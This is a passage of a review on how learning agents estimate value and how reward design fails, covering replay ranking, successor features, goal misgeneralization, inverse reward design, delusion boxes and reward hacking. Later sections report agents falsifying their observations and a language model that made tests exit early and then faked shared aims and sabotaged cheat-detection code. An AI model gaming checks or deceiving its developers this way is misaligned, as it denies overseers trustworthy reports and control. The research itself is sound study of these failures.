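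Fatemi therefore ranks problems by the average squared difference, which works out as

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

With eight attempts, a problem scores 0.25 if the model solves it four times, 0.19 if it solves it two or six times, and 0 if it always or never solves it. The method resembles prioritized replay but ranks whole problems, because GRPO keeps no value estimates from which to compute errors for single steps. Problems that score zero would otherwise never come up again, so the method retests a few of them every ten training steps.

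In a small trial on 1,000 maths problems with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, this ranking beat random selection on two separate maths tests at almost every point over 250 training steps. More than 60 per cent of the problems were impossible or nearly impossible for this model, so the trial favoured any method that learns to skip such problems. Fatemi presents the trial as a proof of concept.

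Other methods store the model's attempts and train on them again. *RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) mixed new attempts with stored ones that a checker had confirmed as correct. Accuracy rose from 38.2 to 39.9 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition, from 19.8 to 22.3 per cent on AIME 2025 and from 77.0 to 82.2 per cent on AMC 2023. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to half a problem on average. The model also needed far fewer updates to reach its previous best, which may matter more in practice.

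*ExGRPO* (2025) stores a model's attempts at problems it solves only some of the time and groups them by how often the model solved each problem. Training remained stable with this method on a weaker model, Llama-3.1 8B, but collapsed when it used only new attempts.

### Where these rankings get their goals

Most of these scores need someone else to say what counts as a good outcome.

| Score | Where its judgment of outcomes comes from |
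|---|---|
| Size of prediction error | The designer's reward |
| Gain | The designer's reward, through the action values |
| Need | None, once the agent has a policy |
| Recency and relevance | None |
| Importance rating | A language model trained on human text |
| Learned usefulness | The reward for each task |
| p(1 − p) | A program that checks answers |

A ranking that depends on the reward also inherits the reward's omissions. Suppose the designer forgot to include wheel damage, so the trip over the loose rock ended with a reward of 0. The error in the quarry falls from 1 to 0.3, and the gain from 0.9 to 0.2. The robot now studies the accident less, even though the damage to its wheel is the same. The relative sizes of rewards matter as well. If the designer doubles the reward for ore, errors about ore double, and the robot spends more of its time on them under prioritized replay.

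Scores that don't use the reward avoid this problem, but they don't account for the robot's goals either. Need reflects where the robot will be, but not what it could gain or lose there. An importance rating reflects what matters to people, so the designer would have to mention batteries and wheels in the prompt to get a rating that suits a robot.

Memories that serve a high-priority goal can also rank low because the danger is rare. The quarry memory came second to a shortcut that saves one step, which was correct under the robot's reward. A designer who considers damage more serious than the reward implies could change the reward or reserve part of the robot's replay for memories of damage. Schaul and colleagues suggest choosing some of each batch of memories by one measure and the rest by another, though their aim was variety. They also cite Narasimhan and colleagues, who replayed a fixed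 share of experiences with positive rewards and filled the rest with negative ones. The robot could likewise use one replay in four for memories of damage, however seldom it visits the places where the damage happened. The designer would still have to decide which memories belong in that group and whether one in four is enough.

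## Estimating the value of unseen situations

Replay improves the robot's estimates only for places it has already visited. When the robot first arrives at a new mine, it has no stored trips there to replay, but it must still choose between a metal ramp, a patch of mud and a long detour. It has to estimate the value of each option from what it learned elsewhere.

### Similarity and prediction

A plain table of values is no help, because a place the robot has never visited has no entry except a starting guess. A formula based on features can cover new places. Suppose the robot has learned

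V = 1 − 0.1 × (moves to the charger) − 0.5 × (share of loose rock)

The ramp is three moves from the charger and has no loose rock, so the formula gives it 0.7, close to the correct value of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The mud is also three moves away with no loose rock, so it gets 0.7 too, although the robot would sink in it. The formula has no term for mud because the robot never needed one before.

Neural networks learn their own features. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes what researchers found inside DQN after it had learned Space Invaders. Screens with similar values had similar internal representations even when they looked different, while screens that looked alike but differed in value had less similar representations. A new screen gets a sensible value if the network represents it like an old one that led to similar rewards, but training does not guarantee this.

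An agent with a world model can also predict where a new place leads. If the robot predicts that the ramp comes out at a place worth 0.81, it can value the ramp at 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73 without having driven on it. For longer plans, it simulates several moves and scores the last state with the value function.

Estimating the value of imagined situations introduces new errors, because the agent may imagine a place it can't reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that set themselves imagined targets and use an estimator to reject infeasible ones. Byrnes points to a different problem. The agent chooses a plan using its learned value function, and the reward corrects that function only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to drive into the gully.

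### Separating what will happen from what it is worth

An ordinary value function also goes out of date when the agent's priorities change, even if the surroundings stay the same. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by splitting the reward into features, φ, and weights, w:

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … = φ·w

The features describe what happened, and the weights are what each feature is worth. The agent learns to predict the discounted total of each feature that will follow an action. These totals are the *successor features*, ψ, and the value of the action is

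Q = ψ·w

The method extends Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts discounted future visits to each state. Mattar and Daw call this quantity "need" in their theory of replay.

The earlier choice on the ridge can be described with two features, one for collecting ore and one for reaching the charger. Going straight down reaches the charger in two moves, so its successor features are 0 for ore and 0.81 for charging. Going by the seam gives 0.9 for ore and 0.729 for charging.

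| Weights | Straight down | By the seam |
|---|---|---|
| Ore 0.3, charging 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Ore 0.05, charging 1 (the price of ore falls) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ore 0.3, charging 5 (the battery is low) | 4.05 | 3.92 |

The robot changes its mind twice without making another trip, because only the weights have changed.

Animals can do something similar. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the weights could represent an animal's changing tastes as it becomes hungry or thirsty. Sotala cites an experiment by Tindell and colleagues in which rats that disliked very salty tastes began to want salt once they were short of it, before they had tasted it while deficient.

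The predictions in ψ depend on what the agent does next, so each set of successor features applies to only one policy. When the weights change a lot, the best policy may be one the agent has never followed. Barreto and colleagues therefore have the agent store successor features for several policies and, in each state, choose the action with the highest value under any of them. If the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy.

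They also prove a limit on how much the agent loses compared with the best policy for the new weights:

loss ≤ [2 / (1 − γ)] × (φ_max × d + ε)

Here φ_max is the largest size of the features, d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest ones the agent has trained on, and ε is the error in the agent's estimates. The guarantee is loose. When the ore's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.05, with γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and no errors, the limit is 20 × 0.25 = 5, although neither trip is now worth more than 0.81.

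The method did much better in practice than this suggests. In one experiment, an agent picked up objects on its way through four rooms, and the rewards for three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, its average return was more than double that of another method of reusing old policies. In a second experiment, an agent trained to move a robot arm to four targets also got better at reaching eight others. But the designers had chosen the distances to all twelve targets as its features, so it already had the features that the new tasks needed.

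The original method assumes that actions keep having the same effects. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) relaxes this assumption by treating old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features. An agent built on this assumption can revalue anything its features describe, but it assigns zero value to anything they leave out, such as mud, until someone adds a feature for it.

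### Generalizing before and after the reward

The methods described so far extend the value function to new cases and leave the reward unchanged. Byrnes argues that the value function is often the wrong place to generalize, and he uses the example of a spider to explain why.

Suppose an animal has evolved a detector that produces a reward of −1 whenever a big spider is in view. A spider behind a curtain is also dangerous, but the detector doesn't respond to it. The animal may fear the hidden spider at first, because the situation resembles seeing one. Suppose it values an evening beside the curtain at −0.6. The evening passes with no reward, so the prediction error is +0.6, and with a learning rate of α = 0.5 the estimate rises to −0.3. After a second such evening it is −0.15, and it continues towards zero as the animal learns that unseen spiders are harmless. If spiders often came out from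 behind the curtain, some of the fear would remain, but the animal could get rid of it by shutting its eyes so that the detector never responded.

This is generalization after the reward, or "downstream" of it in Byrnes's terms. The alternative is to generalize before the reward. A learned predictor uses everything the animal knows to estimate the probability that a spider is near, and the brain calculates the reward from that estimate. If the estimated probability of a hidden spider is 0.8, every evening by the curtain brings a reward of −0.8, and the value settles at −0.8 instead of fading.

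The predictor must not learn from those evenings, or it would also come to predict that nothing was there. Byrnes proposes that the brain pauses this learning at such times. In his account of compassion, a learned model of other people updates only when innate detectors for things like faces and voices pick up a real person. At other times it keeps producing output but doesn't change, which is why people can go on caring about a friend who is far away. He says this is oversimplified, and it has at least one gap. A predictor trained only on real spiders would never learn what isn't a spider, so it must also learn on some occasions when the detector doesn't fire. For a machine, the designer would have to specify those occasions.

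Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, tested a simple arrangement of this kind. A simulated learner moved around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles. It lost 0.045 in reward for each step forward, and a caregiver gave it 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. Only the movement penalty remained, so an ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square.

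A second agent had trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it used those predictions as its reward after the caregiver left. It kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. The same thing happened when the caregiver had rewarded the agent for helping another player by moving a boulder out of the way.

The learned reward also helped when agents trained with one obstacle moved to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from their predicted rewards did significantly better than agents that stopped learning, and their results didn't differ significantly from those of agents that still had the caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explain that a reward model's task is easier than a policy's, because it only evaluates single actions and doesn't have to plan a route. The task was especially easy here, since the goal was a green square in every grid.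 A harder test would use a new goal that looks quite different but that the caregiver would still approve of.

When the researchers trained the reward model on a twelfth of the data, the agent found loops that earned predicted reward without reaching the square. The researchers also describe a problem that more data may not fix. If the caregiver praised the agent for moving the boulder, the agent might learn to value moving boulders, whether or not doing so let the other player get past.

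### Human values in new situations

Sotala's paper describes how people respond to something new. He defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. People form concepts that group situations with similar prospects of reward, and each concept acquires a good or bad feeling, which psychologists call affect. A person assaulted on one street may come to fear the thought of walking there. Someone afraid of snakes may first avoid the zoo and then avoid anyone likely to suggest going there, much as the value of the charger spreads back to the slope and the ridge.

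On this account, people value a new situation by fitting it to their concepts. Emotions help because they respond to what an event means to a person. The death of a parent and a child leaving home look very different, but both can register as a loss and cause sadness. Sotala quotes the psychologists Roseman and Smith, who point out that if cloning became possible, a man who believed he had lost the chance to clone himself would feel sad too. Sotala treats these emotions as sources of reward, so the generalization happens before the reward is produced, as it does with Byrnes's predictor.

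The feeling attached to a concept can outlast the reason for it. In a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people condemned a story about incest and cited the risk of birth defects, although the story had ruled that out. This fits Sotala's account, but the account doesn't settle whether to judge the new case by the original feeling or by the fact that the reason for it no longer applies. Sotala acknowledges that the account makes no new testable predictions yet and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own considered wishes.

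A machine that serves people has to predict what they value in situations where their behavior has never shown it. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the *value generalization problem*. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but nobody could have learned this by watching him, because he has never found one there. Statistics from other people can predict his taste in music, but not his view of a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe. The problem grows as machines become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes.

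His solution is to infer values from other values. The value of an outcome *o* is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and Impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of another outcome, xᵢ. Suppose someone values being stung at −50 and not being stung at 0, and a scorpion in the bedroom raises the chance of a sting from 0 to 0.2. If the scorpion is neither good nor bad in itself, its value is −50 × 0.2 = −10. The machine needs no data about scorpions in bedrooms, only a world model and the person's attitude to being hurt.

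The argument is persuasive for outcomes that matter because of their consequences. It helps less with things people might come to value for their own sake, because r(o) then has to come from somewhere else. Sotala suggests simulating how much reward a person would get from living in the new circumstances. This could favor rewriting the person's brain to be easily pleased, so he adds that the machine should also check its actions against the person's current values. Values can also depend on mistaken beliefs. As de Font-Reaulx notes, someone may value smoking only because he thinks it harmless, and it isn't obvious whether a machine should go by what he wants or what he would want if he knew better.

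A rival view is that people have no single value function to extend. In the 2022 forum discussion *What’s the Relationship Between “Human Values” and the Brain’s Reward System?*, one contributor describes values as a collection of learned strategies for different kinds of decisions. A rule against stealing, for example, doesn't help someone decide how much to give to charity. When a new kind of decision comes up, a person may adopt a broader principle for it, but usually limits the principle so that it doesn't overturn the older rules. The contributor adds that brain circuits act to preserve themselves, which another participant reasonably called a strong claim with simpler alternatives. Sotala also thinks that the order in which people consider moral dilemmas may affect their conclusions, so on either view there may be no single correct extension of a person's values for a machine to find.

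### Goals that agree in training and differ later

An agent can also extend its learned values in unintended ways. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the stated goal was a poor proxy for the intended one.

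In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training.

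Another agent learned to collect keys and open chests, but was rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. The agent came to value the keys themselves, and when there were twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of the CoinRun agent that estimated value had learned a different proxy from the part that chose actions. Someone who inspected only the value estimates could have drawn the wrong conclusion about where the agent would go.

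Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent learns when several fit its training. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, most of them first on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, most of which it had never had to choose between. For about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, giving each object a single score correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

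The agents' early preferences often persisted. An agent trained to reach one object and then another still favoured features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and learned much less about the new object's shape. This resembles blocking in rats. Brown and Young could predict an agent's choices well from its training history, using a simple model of how such preferences grow during training.

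Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse when they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. So there is probably no general rule about which feature an agent will learn, and predictions from one kind of agent may not hold for another.

Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward system would score the drug highly, but the learned value function scores it badly, so they never take it. This seems wise to them, but a designer who had written the reward might think the agent was avoiding what it was built to seek.

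### Evidence from language models

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early, harmless example from language models. Gopher was supposed to evaluate expressions and ask for any missing values, but it asked a question when none were missing. It had apparently learned to ask at least once.

Newer results are more worrying but harder to interpret. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places goal misgeneralization alongside *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice or reward hacking, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. This generalization is clearly unintended, but it is less certain that the model has acquired a different goal, because bad answers on many topics don't by themselves show that it is competently pursuing anything. The maze experiments are better evidence on that point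 because researchers could offer an agent hundreds of choices and check that they were consistent.

Better feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent might learn to give the correct label or to give the label a human engineer would give, and both strategies score perfectly until the agent meets a case that would fool the engineer. Developers can also reward each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where one can check steps separately, and that this evidence doesn't show the method would reveal an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

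The most reliable fix in the games was more varied training. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But the designer has to know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes concentrating training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, which would pick out levels that separate the true goal from its proxy, provided such levels are available.

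Another approach lets the agent keep learning after its environment changes. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with an algorithm for "concept extrapolation" learned the right goal in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward information there. The agent still had to practise in the changed levels, so this approach is no use when a robot's first mistake could destroy it.

### A written reward as evidence

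A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what she wants in those situations, but not in others.

Let w be the true weights, w̃ the weights she wrote, and φ̃ the average feature totals that w̃ produces in the training environment. The model assumes that

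P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

so she is more likely to write a reward that leads to good results in training, judged by what she really wants. The constant β says how good she is at this. The robot applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible w.

In one example, the designer expects grass, dirt and a target, but the robot later encounters lava. The training map has no lava, so the total for lava is zero whatever reward she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of the equation, and the robot learns nothing about it. A literal robot would set the missing weight to 0, whereas this one still allows any value it allowed beforehand.

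Suppose the written reward is 10 for the target and −1 for each square of dirt. One route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and another avoids the lava by crossing five squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −20, 0 or 20.

| True weight of lava | Across the lava | Round it |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −12 | 5 |
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 20 | 28 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 5 |
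| Worst case | −12 | 5 |

Uncertainty about the lava's value isn't enough to keep the robot out of it, because the route through the lava still has the higher average value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava.

In simulations, a robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for lava. In a harder version, no feature identified lava, and the robot received 50 numbers for each square. It still avoided lava when the written reward was based directly on those numbers, but results were much worse when the reward was based on a classifier that first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. A robot that took such a reward literally could drive into lava because the classifier had labelled it as the target. For the robot using inverse reward design, the difficulty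 was finding a weighted sum of the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and working out how uncertain that sum was.

The same caution makes the robot avoid good things. If the unknown square were a pot of gold, the table would be identical and the robot would still go around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure, which works if she is available and the robot can wait. The true reward also has to be among those the robot considers. If the robot described terrain only by amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of them would express what the designer wanted.

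*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the reward designer's job easier by allowing a separate reward for each training environment. The robot combines these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward. If one of the environments contains lava, the designer will probably penalize it there, but the method remains just as uninformative about anything that appears in none of them.

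### When the agent's concepts change

All these methods assume that the terms in the score still refer to something real. Suppose engineers replace the ore robot's battery with a fuel cell, but its reward still depends on the old gauge, which now always reads empty. The drive in Keramati and Gutkin's formula then never changes, so the reward is 0 whatever the robot does, and the robot has no reason to refuel. A term can also keep producing numbers after it has lost its meaning, as the terrain classifier did with lava.

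Learning can cause the same trouble. Say the robot used to sort rocks by colour, and its score gives 0.3 for each kilo of red rock. With a new sensor, it learns a better world model that sorts rocks by mineral and has no category for red rock, so the score has to be translated. All the red rock at the old mine was haematite, an iron ore, so translating "red rock" as either "haematite" or "any red mineral" reproduces the old scores exactly. But 100 kilos of red sandstone would score 0 under the first translation and 30 under the second. The robot can't choose between them from past experience, just as the CoinRun agent couldn't tell from its own whether it was after the coin or the end of the level. If the robot uses successor features, it will also have to relearn its predictions for the new categories.

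One solution is to go back to the reason for the old term. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. The invention of the aeroplane made this unworkable. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala thinks the narrower concept did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. In *Desiderata for a model of human values*, a 2015 blog post, he says any model of values should be able to find such compromises, which it can't do if it records only that people value owning land.

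Under De Font-Reaulx's formula, if the manager wants red rock because it yields iron, sandstone has no value to her. The method works for anything valued as a means, but it eventually reaches things valued for themselves, and the terms for those things may lose their meaning too.

Byrnes's account suggests tying the basic terms to detectors that don't change when the agent learns. Innate responses to faces and voices don't depend on what a person believes about biology, so they can keep retraining the predictor as the person's concepts develop. The predictor then has to extend the value to cases the detectors can't recognize. Byrnes thinks he would care about the suffering of aliens that had no faces and communicated by gurgling, though none of his innate detectors would respond to them. Another person might not care, and neither the detectors nor that person's past experience would show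 which of them had extended the concept correctly.

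## Why a sound score is hard to define

The robot's score can fail even if the designer settles what every term refers to and those meanings never change, because the robot may be unable to observe what the terms describe.

### Goals the agent can't see

Most of the rewards discussed so far reach the agent as a number at every step, but many goals depend on outcomes the agent can't observe. For example, someone in Dominica who donates to prevent malaria in Africa will probably never see the result. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy studies goals of this kind in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*.

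Suppose the ore robot tips each load into one of two chutes, one leading to the smelter and the other to a waste pit. A load is worth 1 in the smelter and 0 in the pit. The robot observes the same thing whichever chute it uses, so it can never learn which is which. If both possibilities are equally likely and γ = 0.9, its expected discounted total is 5, while always using the smelter chute would give 10. Kosoy's simplest example has this structure, and it is unlearnable even though no mistake is irreversible.

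The designer could replace the unseen reward with the robot's own estimate, 0.5 per load. The expected total is still 5, but the loss no longer shows. A robot that knew the right chute would also get 5 in estimated reward, so there would seem to be nothing to learn.

Kosoy addresses this by allowing only rewards that depend on differences an agent could detect. She treats two states as the same if every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of observations in both. If no experiment can distinguish a state from an even chance of being in either of two others, its reward must be the average of theirs. She proves that for every continuous reward of this kind, the agent can carry out an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward.

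The experiment may interfere with the agent's work. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but this sets off the machinery and ruins the paperclips, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. Kosoy's algorithm alternates between ordinary work and experiments. If the ore robot needs 10 steps to inspect the smelter, inspecting it once every 100 steps takes a tenth of its time, and once every 1,000 steps takes a hundredth.

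Kosoy proves a limit on how much such an agent loses compared with one that knew its environment from the start. The proof assumes that the experiments don't take too long on average and that no mistake is permanent. The method also can't represent some reasonable goals. For example, a bodyguard robot might need to block a bullet with its own body, but it would observe nothing after being destroyed, so its reward must be the same whether or not the person survives. Kosoy suggests relying on an outside adviser in such cases but leaves the details to future work.

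### The delusion box

An agent scored on its observations may find it easier to falsify them than to achieve the goal. Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it chooses. For the ore robot, a photograph of a full ore bin taped over the camera would serve as one.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 per step, honest work earns *r*, and the agent gives probability P to the box's existence. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), since the agent might earn the full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore prefers the box once

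P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is 2/3 if honest work earns 0.5, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. The agent can raise P by exploring, so P will eventually pass any threshold below 1.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for agents that pursue a goal defined by observations and for agents that try to predict their observations. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't consistently choose the box. Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs. The arguments also concern agents that maximise expected reward perfectly. An agent guided by learned values might avoid the box, as people avoid addictive drugs.

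Daniel Dewey argued that agents would rearrange their surroundings to collect reward without doing what their designers intended. He proposed making the agent uncertain about its own utility function, the rule for scoring how good an outcome is. The agent considers many possible utility functions, estimates from experience how probable each one is, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. It then treats a high reading on a reward meter only as evidence about what is good.

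Hibbard proposed that the agent should learn a model of its environment and score what the model says is happening:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

Here *h* is the agent's history of actions and observations, *q* is the learned model, and *z* is one possible course of hidden events. For the ore robot, *z* includes the amount of ore in the bin. If the robot knows that it taped a photograph over its camera, its estimate of the ore doesn't change.

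In his main example, the world consists of three bits that follow a fixed rule, except that one of them breaks it one time in a hundred. The agent sees two of the bits and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third, which it can work out with certainty from what it sees. It can also overwrite its observations, but then its chance of being right soon drops to 0.99 and later falls towards one half as unseen exceptions accumulate. It therefore leaves its observations alone.

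Hibbard's agent protects its senses only because it still needs them. He notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would place no extra value on continuing to observe. He also acknowledges that his case rests on examples, not on a general proof. Another difficulty is that the designer has to describe the target before knowing what model the agent will learn. The description "the bit you can't see" matches exactly one variable in the example, but "ore in the bin" may match no variable in a learned model, or several.

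An agent can still delude itself when it is scored on its model of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that Hibbard's argument needs a utility function that is independent of the delusion. Whether the camera shows a full bin is also a fact about the world, so an agent scored on that fact could succeed by putting a photograph of a full bin in front of the camera.

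A second danger affects agents that learn their utility function from evidence. Suppose a robot thinks its task is equally likely to be a hard one, from which it expects a utility of 0.4, or an easy one, from which it expects 1. If it can arrange to see only evidence for the easy task, and doesn't correct for having done so, its expected utility rises from 0.7 to 1.

An agent scored on how well it satisfies people could raise its score by changing what they want. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator, and proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. If a robot judges next year's results by what a mine manager wants today, it gains nothing by making her easier to please. But she may also change her mind for good reasons, so someone has to decide which changes the robot should accept.

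### When a proxy can be hacked

Even an agent that sees the world accurately usually has a score that only approximates the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving such a proxy could make things worse. Let J₁ be a policy's average return under the true reward and J₂ its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

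J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In the example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each row gives the rewards for the three rooms in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

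The safe rows are no longer safe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, for example, one policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. The proxy ranks the first policy higher (1 versus 0.9), but its true value is lower (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent can choose any stochastic policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help.

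The proof is easiest for agents that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one plan. Suppose an unhackable proxy and the true reward agree on a best plan and a worst plan. Mixing these two in different proportions gives every value in between. Now suppose a third plan is worth the same as a mixture with 60 per cent of the best plan under the true reward, but the same as a mixture with 80 per cent under the proxy. A mixture with 70 per cent is then better than the third plan under the true reward and worse under the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. The two percentages must therefore match for every plan, so both rewards rank all plans identically.

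With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects one condition in that theorem to require that the policies' average visits to states and actions don't all lie on a single line. With two policies, for instance, a proxy can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally. The same paper extends the impossibility result to errors in an agent's world model and finds no matching guarantee for finite sets.

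Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some very good behaviour scores badly on it, even if the agent would never discover that behaviour. For example, it hardly matters that a dishwashing robot's reward would give no credit for solving climate change, because the robot is unlikely to learn to do that. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

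*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, offers a definition of reward hacking meant for realistic cases. It starts from a reference policy, such as the way people do the job now, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. Suppose human drivers deliver 50 kilos of ore a day. If the robot maximises its proxy and delivers 40, it has hacked the proxy, but if it delivers 60 it hasn't, even if a better reward would have led to 90. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that, under its assumptions, a reward corrected with human feedback is not hackable.

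Another approach is to trust the proxy less where it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward where several value estimates disagree or human ratings vary, and reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer cases of hacking in experiments with simulated raters. The method assumes that errors in the reward are larger where there is more disagreement, so it offers no protection when the estimates and ratings agree but are wrong.

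### When hacking changes what the agent values

Reward hacking can do more harm than wasting a training run. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that allowed such cheating. One trick was to make the test program exit early with a success signal.

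The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and attempted sabotage when asked to work on code for detecting cheating. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted more independently.

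When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. They think the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with bad intentions, and that the instruction broke that association. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers gave the model information on how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked.

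### How much a safe objective has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general argument about capable agents. A *consequentialist* objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The paper compares two agents that know nothing about what their designer wants. One acts at random, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there, and does little harm. The other knows exactly how the world works and maximises an arbitrary reward, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a threshold, V†, set between the values the two agents achieve.

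They then ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to keep a perfect maximiser above the threshold. Their answer is at least

(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ ε) bits

Here ε is roughly the best average result from maximising an arbitrary reward, with an allowance for variation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coin flips that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. The last term, *p*, is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. When *p* is small, any given safe outcome is usually out of reach, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

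Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent for an energy grid that is rewarded for preventing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks once she knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to rule out in advance.

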